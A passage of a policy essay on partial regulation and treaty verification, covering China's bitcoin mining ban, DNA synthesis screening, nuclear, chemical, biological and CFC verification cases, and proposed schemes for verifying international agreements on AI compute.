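China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining drove some miners abroad, while others evaded it at home. Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to add transactions to the currency's shared record, and the winners earn new coins. Beijing cited financial stability and energy conservation as reasons for the ban, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. Two organisations have estimated China's share of the world's mining power since the ban.

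| Date | China's share | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021, as the crackdown began | 44% | University of Cambridge |
| July 2021 | 0% | University of Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21% | University of Cambridge |
| October 2025 | 14% | Hashrate Index |
| Spring 2026 | 12% | Hashrate Index |

The zero was probably wrong, because Cambridge located miners by their internet addresses, which a miner can disguise by connecting through another country. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), which reported the rebound, described covert operations and said that some miners had probably never stopped but had become less careful about hiding. The two organisations also use different methods, so the fall from 21 to 14 per cent may not be real.

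Many miners did leave China. *Despite ban, Bitcoin mining continues in China* (Morris, 2022) mentions that miners fled to Kazakhstan, which had about 18 per cent of the world's mining power by August 2021. The United States gained the most and had 37.8 per cent by January 2022, according to Forkast's *China banned Bitcoin mining and became world’s No.2 Bitcoin miner*.

Bitcoin's design made leakage almost certain. The network pays out the same number of new coins about every ten minutes, however many machines compete for them. When Chinese machines went offline, the remaining miners earned more, which gave them a reason to buy more machines. The network's total computing power fell by about half during the crackdown and had recovered by the end of the year.

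The move also made mining dirtier. Alex de Vries and colleagues estimated in *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (2022) that the carbon emitted per unit of electricity rose by about 17 per cent, partly because miners had lost access to Chinese hydropower. In Kazakhstan, which burns a lot of coal, the new demand contributed to power shortages, so the government taxed miners and cut their electricity. A place that receives displaced activity may therefore adopt its own rules once the activity causes problems there.

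Miners in China have since settled in provinces with cheap energy. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025) names Xinjiang, in the far west, where miners also use surplus data-centre capacity. Local officials have the least reason to investigate under these conditions, because the miners pay for power and buildings that would otherwise earn nothing.

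A country's share of mining can also fall while its mining power grows. Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%* puts the network's computing power in October 2025 at 1,083 exahashes (billion billion calculations) per second, roughly six times its level before the ban. At that level, a 14 per cent share would give China about twice the mining power it had in May 2021. Newer machines need much less electricity for each calculation, so the electricity used for mining in China may still have fallen.

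Whether China's ban on bitcoin mining worked depends on its purpose. The ban drove out a large, open industry and may have saved electricity, and for those purposes it didn't matter where the miners went. If the goal had been to reduce bitcoin mining worldwide, the ban would have achieved almost nothing.

### Places that invite what others restrict

Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, was created under a 2013 law that let special zones write many of their own rules. Companies there can choose regulations from a list of countries or propose their own. Minicircle, an American start-up, has given customers there a gene therapy meant to build muscle and slow ageing, at a reported price of $25,000. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved the therapy.

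Honduras has found the zone hard to close. Its congress repealed the law in 2022 and its supreme court declared such zones unconstitutional in 2024, but Próspera continued to operate. The company behind it had already brought an international arbitration claim against Honduras for almost $11 billion, about a third of the country's yearly output. A government that invites a lightly regulated industry may therefore lose some of its power to reverse that decision.

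Montana is trying something similar inside a federation. In 2023 it extended access to experimental drugs to patients who are not terminally ill. A May 2025 law lets the state license clinics to offer drugs that have passed only the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety in a small number of people. These clinics must spend 2 per cent of their net profits helping Montanans get such treatments.

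Montana's licence cannot lift the federal ban on selling unapproved drugs, which has only narrow exceptions, so a manufacturer that supplies a clinic there still risks action by the FDA. As with cannabis, the state is relying on weak federal enforcement. But the FDA would be dealing with only a few manufacturers, and they also want its approval to sell in every other state.

These places do little damage to medical regulation elsewhere. Few patients can pay for the treatment and the journey, and most of the physical risk falls on the person who chose it. Desperate patients may choose badly, so their own governments have good reason to warn them. Other countries can still tolerate a clinic on Roatán, though not a zone that applied the same approach to research on contagious viruses.

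### Screening orders for DNA

Companies make synthetic DNA to order from a genetic sequence that the customer sends in. Nearly all orders are for legitimate research and medicine, but some sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with known threats and check who the customer is. Because companies send the DNA by post, a buyer can use a supplier with lax screening without travelling.

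Many of the leading suppliers have screened orders voluntarily for more than a decade, through an industry group called the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Experts estimate that about 20 per cent of orders still go unscreened, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a report from the American advocacy group ARI. The protection is weaker than that figure suggests, because smaller suppliers screen less consistently. The firms that screen 80 per cent of orders may therefore be much less than 80 per cent of the roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, and a malicious customer, unlike an ordinary one, has a reason to seek out the others.

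Some companies that do screen orders screen them badly. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, cites a 2025 test in which many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Other experts disputed the test's method, but the report says that several unpublished studies, including one its authors worked on, support the general finding. Its authors also had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office, and nobody asked them any questions.

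The paper nevertheless argues that one lax supplier does not undo everyone else's work. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police trace stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, and thefts fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars did. Similarly, a malicious buyer who doesn't know which suppliers screen has to risk being reported to the police.

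Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA screening, worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande to model a buyer who may give up, get caught, or fail and try again. In their model, screening by a few suppliers achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly once coverage passes 50 to 60 per cent. They conclude that 80 per cent is a sensible target. They supply the model only on request.

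A simpler calculation gives a similar pattern. Suppose screening catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders, half of the caught orders lead to an arrest, and a buyer who is still free always tries again.

| Suppliers that screen | Buyer succeeds if he picks suppliers at random | Buyer succeeds if he knows who doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 71% | 100% |
| 80% | 44% | 100% |
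| 100% | 18% | 18% |

If police never investigated the orders that suppliers caught, all of these buyers would eventually succeed, even with every supplier screening. Reporting an order therefore matters as much as refusing it.

Any scheme that publicly rewards suppliers that screen can also help malicious buyers. Customers need to know which companies screen before they can prefer them, but a public list also makes it easier to find the companies that don't. IFP opposes such lists for this reason and prefers national mandates, under which a buyer has to assume that any supplier in the country may be screening.

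### A rule for federal money

In 2024 the Biden administration told researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened orders, but it let the companies vouch for their own screening. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days. The White House issued it on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit.

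The new policy takes full effect in October 2027. Suppliers that want certification must check their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that a federal standards agency has verified. The agency will also test suppliers with mock orders. A buyer that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. These machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised.

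A rule that grantees must buy from certified suppliers doesn't cover privately funded buyers, who do an estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Certification may also reveal which suppliers do not screen orders, since grantees have to know where they are allowed to buy.

A bipartisan Senate bill would require screening in the private sector too. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in asking for such a law. Congress had not passed one by mid-November.

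Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that the European Commission has proposed compulsory screening, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue. The EU may adopt the proposal in 2027, and national authorities would enforce it. Britain has only voluntary guidance. China, where a third of the gene-length suppliers operate, has no national screening policy, although some of its largest suppliers belong to the industry consortium.

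The technology is changing faster than these laws. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a day after the American policy came out, that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough because laboratories have become better at assembling genes from short pieces. They added that AI agents may make many current checks inadequate. All three work for Sentinel Bio and accept that they may one day have to give screening a lower priority.

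### Whether a patchy rule is worse than none

Critics of partial rules say that careful people obey them and lose business to careless ones. DNA suppliers make this complaint themselves. Jason Gammack, whose company sells DNA, calls voluntary screening "largely an honor system". In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he warns that a company that skips screening may win the order. If enough customers switched to such companies, the voluntary rule would have made the market more dangerous.

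The cost of screening suggests that this need not happen. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, while a typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. Even if the supplier repeated the check for every order, it would add 7 to 20 per cent to the price with a human reviewer but less than 2 per cent with AI assistance, which is unlikely to make a university change suppliers.

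Malicious buyers are the most likely to switch to unscreened suppliers, whatever the price. But without any rule, they could have bought from every supplier, so their switching does not by itself leave the world worse off. It may do so if governments believe the rule has solved the problem, or if the buyers end up where nobody keeps records. A partial rule is worse than none only if the displaced activity becomes more harmful or harder to see. Bitcoin mining became somewhat more harmful when it was displaced, because each unit of electricity it used came to produce more carbon.

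Partial rules can also spread beyond the places that adopt them. A company that sells in the EU has to follow EU rules there, and it may follow them everywhere if that is cheaper than making two versions of its product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the *Brussels effect* in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book. She argues that it requires a large market, a regulator able to enforce strict rules, a product that is hard to vary by country, and a rule aimed at consumers, who will not move abroad to avoid it.

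Phone chargers fit her conditions well. The EU required new phones to have a USB-C socket from the end of 2024, and Apple switched its iPhones to USB-C worldwide in 2023. Privacy law had a mixed effect. In 2018 Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's data protection law to customers everywhere. That same year, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish company's terms to its American ones so that the law would not cover them.

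AI companies can often offer different products in different jurisdictions. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation, while releasing it elsewhere. Rules about how a company trains a model are more likely to affect its products elsewhere, because training is expensive and a company would rather do it once.

The American market has begun to influence DNA suppliers in a similar way. IFP spoke to a supplier in Germany that adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal research grants. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases, and think that US screening requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The November policy will cover fewer orders because it applies only to buyers with federal money. NTI points out that suppliers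 with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and a malicious buyer needs to find only one such supplier.

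## Detecting a breach that a government hides

Britain and China don't claim to require DNA screening, so anyone can see those gaps. A government can also accept a rule, report that it is complying, and break the rule in secret. In *verification*, others check whether a government is keeping a rule it has accepted. This usually starts from a *declaration*, in which the government lists its relevant sites, materials and activities.

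A declaration is incorrect if it misdescribes something it lists, and incomplete if it leaves something out. A tax inspector can check a declared bank account by asking the bank for a statement, but the statement won't reveal an undeclared account at another bank. Treaty inspectors have the same difficulty, and most of the serious breaches they missed involved things that governments had never declared.

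### Accounting for nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have the longest experience of detecting hidden breaches. Madden, who evaluates *safeguards* for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes them in *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* as technical measures to verify that nuclear material in peaceful use does not go into weapons. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them and to let the agency check all its nuclear material.

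The main method is bookkeeping. For each part of a plant, the operator records what comes in and what goes out, and once in every accounting period measures what is there:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. According to its records, 520 kg should remain. If the measured stock is 517 kg, 3 kg is missing. Someone may have taken it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong.

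The agency uses the *significant quantity* to judge how much missing material matters. This is the approximate amount with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", allowing for losses during manufacture. The agency also sets *timeliness goals* for how soon inspectors should notice that a significant quantity is missing. These goals depend on how quickly a country could turn the material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming it has already built and tested everything else. The figures below come from the IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary, and the 2022 edition keeps the same quantities and conversion times.

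| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

As the top row shows, a country that took plutonium metal just after an inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the goal required anyone to notice. Monthly inspections are a compromise between that danger and the cost of keeping inspectors at a plant all the time.

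Inspectors rarely measure everything. The 2001 glossary gives 90 per cent as a "high" chance of detection and 20 per cent as a "low" one, and inspectors choose their sample size accordingly. Suppose a store holds 100 identical containers and a country would have to empty five of them to get a significant quantity, roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors who open 37 at random have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty container. If a single container held that much, they would have to open 90 for the same chance. Inspectors can therefore check far fewer items when a violation involves many of them.

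Accounting is weaker at very large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 per cent, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants therefore rely more on seals and cameras, which the agency treats as complements to accounting. A broken or altered seal shows inspectors that somebody may have opened a container, though seals do not prevent this. Cameras record what happens between visits.

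In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, which can help it look beyond the sites that governments declare.

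### Iraq in 1991

Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared and found all of it. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The inspectors did not enter those buildings because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there.

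In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council required it to disclose its nuclear programme and gave the IAEA far wider powers to inspect. An Iraqi engineer who had defected described electromagnetic separators, huge machines for enriching uranium that the United States had used in the 1940s and most experts considered obsolete. In June inspectors photographed trucks carrying such equipment away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In July Iraq admitted that it had worked on three methods of enrichment. It was still far from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb.

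Another secret came out in 1995, after a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein defected. In August 1990 Iraq had begun a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the reactor fuel that inspectors had been checking and make a bomb within months. The bombing of Iraq in early 1991 interrupted the plan, and inspectors later accounted for the fuel. Iraq had declared this fuel correctly, but could have made a bomb from it before inspectors next had cause for alarm.

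The IAEA already had a legal right to request special inspections at undeclared places, but it had no information about where to look. In 1993 it started Programme 93+2, which aimed to check "both the correctness and the completeness" of declarations, as the 2022 glossary puts it. Existing agreements allowed some of the new measures, such as wiping surfaces at places inspectors already visited and testing the dust for traces of enrichment. Other measures needed new consent from countries, so in 1997 the agency adopted a model *Additional Protocol* for them to sign.

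A country with an Additional Protocol must also report on its uranium mines, its nuclear research and the factories that make key equipment, such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, sometimes at two hours' notice, and certain other places within a day. A government that wants to hide a programme then has to keep a false story consistent across many more records and places.

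The Additional Protocol is voluntary. The IAEA reported to its General Conference that by June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. Even for a state that has one, the agency evaluates everything it knows about the country before it draws the *broader conclusion* that all nuclear material there is in peaceful use. In its report on 2024, the IAEA drew that conclusion for 75 states. For 61 others with the protocol, it could vouch only for the material they had declared.

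A year later, the agency could still give its strongest assurance for only 75 states, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). That is about two in five of the states it inspects. A state can lack this assurance without being accused of a breach. Ukraine did not get it for 2025 because the war kept inspectors from some of its material, though they found nothing suspicious. Iran is a more serious case, because inspectors could not verify the highly enriched uranium it had previously declared.

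Even in its broader conclusion, the agency reports only that it found no *indications* of undeclared material or activities. The strength of that reassurance depends on how likely inspectors would be to detect a secret programme if one existed, and nobody can measure that likelihood for programmes that remain hidden.

### Chemical weapons and the unused inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons and has its own inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They watched members destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, the last of them in the United States in July 2023. They also visit ordinary chemical plants that handle chemicals that could be used to make weapons.

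The treaty covers undeclared sites through *challenge inspections*. Any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. It may get only 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its members agree that the request is frivolous or abusive. The government can cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, and it can take up to four and a half days to let inspectors into the site.

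No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one has to explain its suspicion, which may expose a spy or reveal what its satellites can see. An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and makes the suspect look innocent. The suspect can also request an inspection of the accuser in return. In 2018, six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, but Britain did not request a challenge inspection.

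The threat of an inspection may deter some violations even if no inspection takes place, but it did not deter Syria. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had carried all of them away by June 2014. The OPCW then found gaps in the declaration, which Syria amended about 20 times over the following decade. By early 2025, inspectors had settled only 7 of the 26 questions they had raised. OPCW investigators also concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in several attacks after Syria joined.

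After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited the OPCW to return, and its teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. The organisation said that more than 100 places might be connected with the old programme, several times as many as Assad's government had declared. Inspectors still had to work out which of them had held weapons, and some had been bombed or looted. The new authorities gave inspectors access they had not obtained in ten years of questioning Assad's government, but could not restore lost records.

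### Biological weapons and the scientists who talked

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, expanded its biological weapons programme after the treaty took effect in 1975. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

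In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected otherwise but could not prove it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed. Matthew Meselson and colleagues then mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Their 1994 study in *Science* showed that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

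Biological inspectors could not rely on accounting for material, as nuclear inspectors do. A country has to make or acquire its plutonium, so inspectors can add up what it has produced and used. But a laboratory can grow a large amount of bacteria from a tiny sample, so measuring its stock would reveal little. Because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, inspectors would have to judge what the staff intended. The Acheson-Lilienthal advisers feared that inspectors of atomic plants would face the same problem.

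Governments negotiated an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch cheaters and could expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. A new working group took up verification in 2023 and was meant to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the treaty, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain how it would work. The working group had not agreed on a system by the end of the year, which left the question for 2026 and for a review conference due by the end of 2027.

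### A banned gas in the air

The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors either, and relies on the production figures that governments report. It banned chemicals including CFC-11, a gas that factories used to make insulating foam. Production for such uses should have stopped everywhere by 2010. Old foam and refrigerators still release the gas, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly.

Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, after 2012. New production was the most likely explanation, although no government had reported any. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) compared measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with wind records. They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes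 a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. They could not trace the rest, partly because large areas of the world had no suitable station nearby.

Environmental campaigners had also found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. China's government inspected factories and closed illegal producers. Global emissions then fell from about 70,000 tonnes in 2018 to about 52,000 in 2019, close to their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes.

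This violation was unusually easy to detect because CFC-11 stays in the air for decades, nature doesn't produce it, and scientists had measured it for years before anyone cheated. It also helped that the illegal producers seem to have been hiding from Beijing as well as the rest of the world. Beijing had little reason to damage its reputation to protect a few cheap foam factories, whereas Iraq's government ran its secret programme itself.

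| Hidden breach | What outsiders could check at the time | What exposed it | Time until exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment programme | Declared nuclear material | Defeat in war, a defector and wider inspection powers | About ten years |
| Syria's remaining chemical weapons | Declared sites, plus a challenge inspection that nobody requested | Questions about the declaration, then further attacks | Doubts within a year, with the full extent still unknown in 2025 |
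| The Soviet biological programme | Nothing | Defectors, then a new government | 14 to 17 years |
| CFC-11 production | Reported figures, and the air | Monitoring stations | About five years |

Routine checks of declared sites exposed none of these breaches except, in part, Syria's. Most of the evidence came from people with inside knowledge and from physical traces. Both sources could also help reveal a hidden AI breach, although AI leaves fewer traces outside the building than a chemical factory does.

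### What there is to count in AI

Inspectors can track the specialised chips that train AI models much as they track plutonium, because the chips are expensive and only a few factories can make them. A trained model is harder to track because it is a file that anyone can copy, like a culture of bacteria. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds on the IAEA's framework and proposes accounting for how these chips are used. The proposal covers only activities that need thousands of advanced chips for several months, because checking smaller ones would mean intruding on ordinary computing. The paper is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, and had not been through formal peer review.

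Under their scheme, companies and governments would declare their large groups of chips and what they had used them for. A verifier would then have to establish four things:

- the declared work really took place as described;
- the models and data involved obey the rule, for example by passing a safety test;
- the declared chips did no large undeclared work;
- nobody has a large undeclared group of chips.

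The first two checks test whether the declaration is correct, and the others test whether it is complete. A cheat needs to defeat only one of them and will choose the weakest. If a treaty had a 90 per cent chance of catching a false training record but only a 10 per cent chance of finding a secret data centre, its chance of catching a careful cheat would be about 10 per cent.

Chip-hours can be accounted for much as uranium is. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the declared work adds up to 6.5 million, 0.7 million remain unexplained. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a plausible figure for an advanced chip, the unexplained hours would allow about 10²⁴ operations. That is 1 per cent of the 10²⁶ at which the FRONTIER Act would begin to apply, so a hundred such gaps would reach the threshold. As with plutonium, small errors matter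 when the total is large.

Random sampling would also help inspectors detect a hidden breach. If 1 per cent of the chips in a very large data centre were doing forbidden work, and inspectors could tell what any one chip had been doing, checking about 230 at random would give them a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one misused chip. Sampling would be of little use against a violation that needed only a handful of chips.

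### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle cover all four tasks without the others:

1. Security features inside the chips could restrict them to approved system software and keep signed records of their work.
2. Devices attached to the network between chips could copy the data passing through and compare it with the declared work.
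3. Sensors could measure power use and similar signals, while a separate set of trusted computers repeated samples of the declared work.
4. Whistleblower programmes could protect and reward staff who report violations.
5. Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. National intelligence agencies could use their own spies and technical means.

The head of an AI company will worry more about inspectors stealing its models than about being caught. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a similar problem for nuclear negotiators, whose treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, so they did not need to dismantle the missiles.

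The nearest equivalent for AI is *confidential computing*, in which hardware runs a program that both sides have approved and releases only an agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail". Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted an early version with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy non-profit. Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could defeat current versions.

Fujimoto and Benz see a deeper difference from nuclear arms control. Nuclear inspectors make physical measurements that other experts can repeat, but there is no accepted way to establish whether an AI system will cause harm. This objection applies mainly to the second of the four tasks. Inspectors can count chips and perhaps chip-hours without understanding the model, but a rule that allows only "safe" models depends on tests that scientists still dispute. Baker and colleagues also treat writing good rules as a separate,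 unsolved problem.

Testing products that the public can use would not be enough either, because it would miss models that a government or company keeps for itself, as well as trouble that starts during testing, like the Hugging Face break-in.

### What exists and what is only designed

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, sorted 20 hardware measures by how close they are to use. In Ansari's ratings, the measures that a treaty would need most, including meters inside chips and mathematical proof of how a developer trained a model, are also among the least developed. The table combines these ratings with those of Baker and colleagues.

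| What to check | What it could reveal | State in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in a data centre | Whether the declared number is present and stays there | Inspectors could count them now |
| Chips from factory to scrapyard | Whether some have disappeared | Engineers could build a registry without new science |
| Power use and heat | Large sites, and roughly how hard they are working | Usable now for rough detection |
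| Records of training | Whether a model came from the declared work | Methods published, none ready for a treaty |
| Meters and signed logs inside chips | How much work each chip did, and of what kind | Some components exist, but no secure system |
| Staff | Violations of any kind | Possible now, with unknown effectiveness |

The evidence that power use can reveal AI training is still incomplete. Large training runs draw a great deal of electricity for a long time, but so do climate models and other scientific computing. Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based test would confuse the two. Software that also monitors network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only when the operator cooperated. Nobody had systematically tested it against an operator trying to evade detection.

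Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips containing them to come into use. If a firm had started in April 2026, the meters would become common between late 2031 and early 2034. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. But the processor's own designers, cited by Ansari, warn that early versions may compromise on security and that strong physical protection could take several years.

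Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the shortage of tools, because access can often replace technology. International inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. This needs no new technology, but the United States and China would have to let foreigners into some of their most sensitive buildings. Better technology would reduce the access that each government has to grant, which might make an agreement easier to accept.

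They also recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Such sites may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so even small ones could matter. Chips come from so few factories that inspectors could record new ones as they leave. Tracking chips sold before the system began would be harder, because inspectors would have to rely on owners to declare them, as the OPCW had to rely on Syria to declare its old chemical stocks. This gap in the records would shrink only as those chips wore out or became obsolete.

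Ansari argues that chips, like nuclear seals, should show evidence of tampering. This protection does not have to be perfect, because even a powerful state would find it impractical to alter thousands of chips individually without leaving traces. A hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacture would be more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run. Governments that distrust each other's suppliers would therefore have to examine both the chip designs and samples of the finished chips.

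A limit on compute also becomes less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations and can improve a finished model with much less computing than it took to train. Baker and colleagues accept that no verification system could permanently prevent a given ability from spreading. They think such a system could still be used to monitor the most advanced models and give governments time to prepare defences before others catch up.

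Staff are the most readily available source of information, and a large project has many of them. If 200 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is about 87 per cent. With 20 people it is 18 per cent. But people in a secret programme do not decide independently, since the government can watch them all and threaten their families. Biopreparat had an enormous staff, yet Pasechnik did not defect until 14 years after the treaty took effect, which suggests that the chance per person can be far below 1 per cent.

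### Adding weak checks together

Several weak checks can be effective together. If six checks are independent and each has a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent, so the chance that at least one catches it is about 88 per cent.

Six checks catch far fewer violations if they all rely on the same declaration. Suppose half of all cheats write a false declaration that fools every check, and each check has an independent 60 per cent chance of catching each of the others. Each check then catches 30 per cent of violations on average, but all six together catch only about 50 per cent. If every false declaration either fooled all the checks or failed all of them, the six together would catch only 30 per cent, the same as one check alone.

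The checks also have to be able to detect the same breach. Six ways to examine declared data centres do not help to find an undeclared one. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", which is plausible because the layers combine hardware, outside sensors and people. But the sensor layer compares its measurements with the declared work, and a government that controls the building may be able to influence several layers at once. Whistleblowers and foreign intelligence are valuable partly because they don't depend on the declaration.

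False alarms cause a different difficulty. Suppose one data centre in 100 is breaking the rule, and a test has a 90 per cent chance of flagging it and a 5 per cent chance of flagging an innocent one. These are the IAEA's "high" detection rate and its usual upper limit on false alarms. Among 10,000 data centres, the test would produce these results:

| | Breaking the rule | Keeping the rule | Total |
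|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the test | 90 | 495 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged data centres are breaking the treaty, so a treaty body that treated every flag as proof would be right about 15 per cent of the time. If it gave the flagged sites a second, independent test with the same error rates, 81 violating sites and about 25 compliant ones would be flagged again, and an accusation would then be right about 77 per cent of the time. However, 19 of the 100 violating sites would go undetected instead of 10.

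Inspectors therefore need a way to follow up an alarm without yet accusing the government of a breach. Baker and colleagues suggest that they first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site and demand more intrusive checks there, and only later seek a temporary shutdown or partial penalties. Each step needs the cooperation of the government under suspicion. A treaty can make refusal a breach in its own right, as nuclear safeguards do in effect, so that a government can't escape a finding of breach by keeping inspectors out. An innocent government may still refuse in order to protect military or commercial secrets, and the other members then have to decide how to respond when they can prove only the refusal.

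## Penalties, payments and withdrawal

A government that has broken a rule, or that keeps out the inspectors who could check, may ignore complaints. Hamilton argued that a central authority whose laws bind only governments must then choose between war and doing nothing. In *The Federalist 16* (1787), he called war the "violent death" of a union. Without a large central army, some members would have to fight others, and the stronger side would probably win whether or not it had kept the rules. A large offender would find allies among neighbours that had neglected the same duty, or among foreign powers.

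Hamilton thought the American confederation was already close to a "more natural death" than civil war, because the obedient states were copying the offenders instead of fighting them. A state that had not paid its share could also claim that it could not afford to, and the others could rarely disprove this clearly enough to justify force.

In the United Netherlands, a union of seven provinces, each province owed a share of the common costs. When some did not pay, the others covered the shortfall and tried to recover the money later, and more than once the union collected it by armed force. In *The Federalist 20* (1787), Madison and Hamilton thought collecting by force was possible only in a union where one member was stronger than all the rest and several were too small to resist, and "utterly impracticable" in a union with several strong members.

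### Fines without an army

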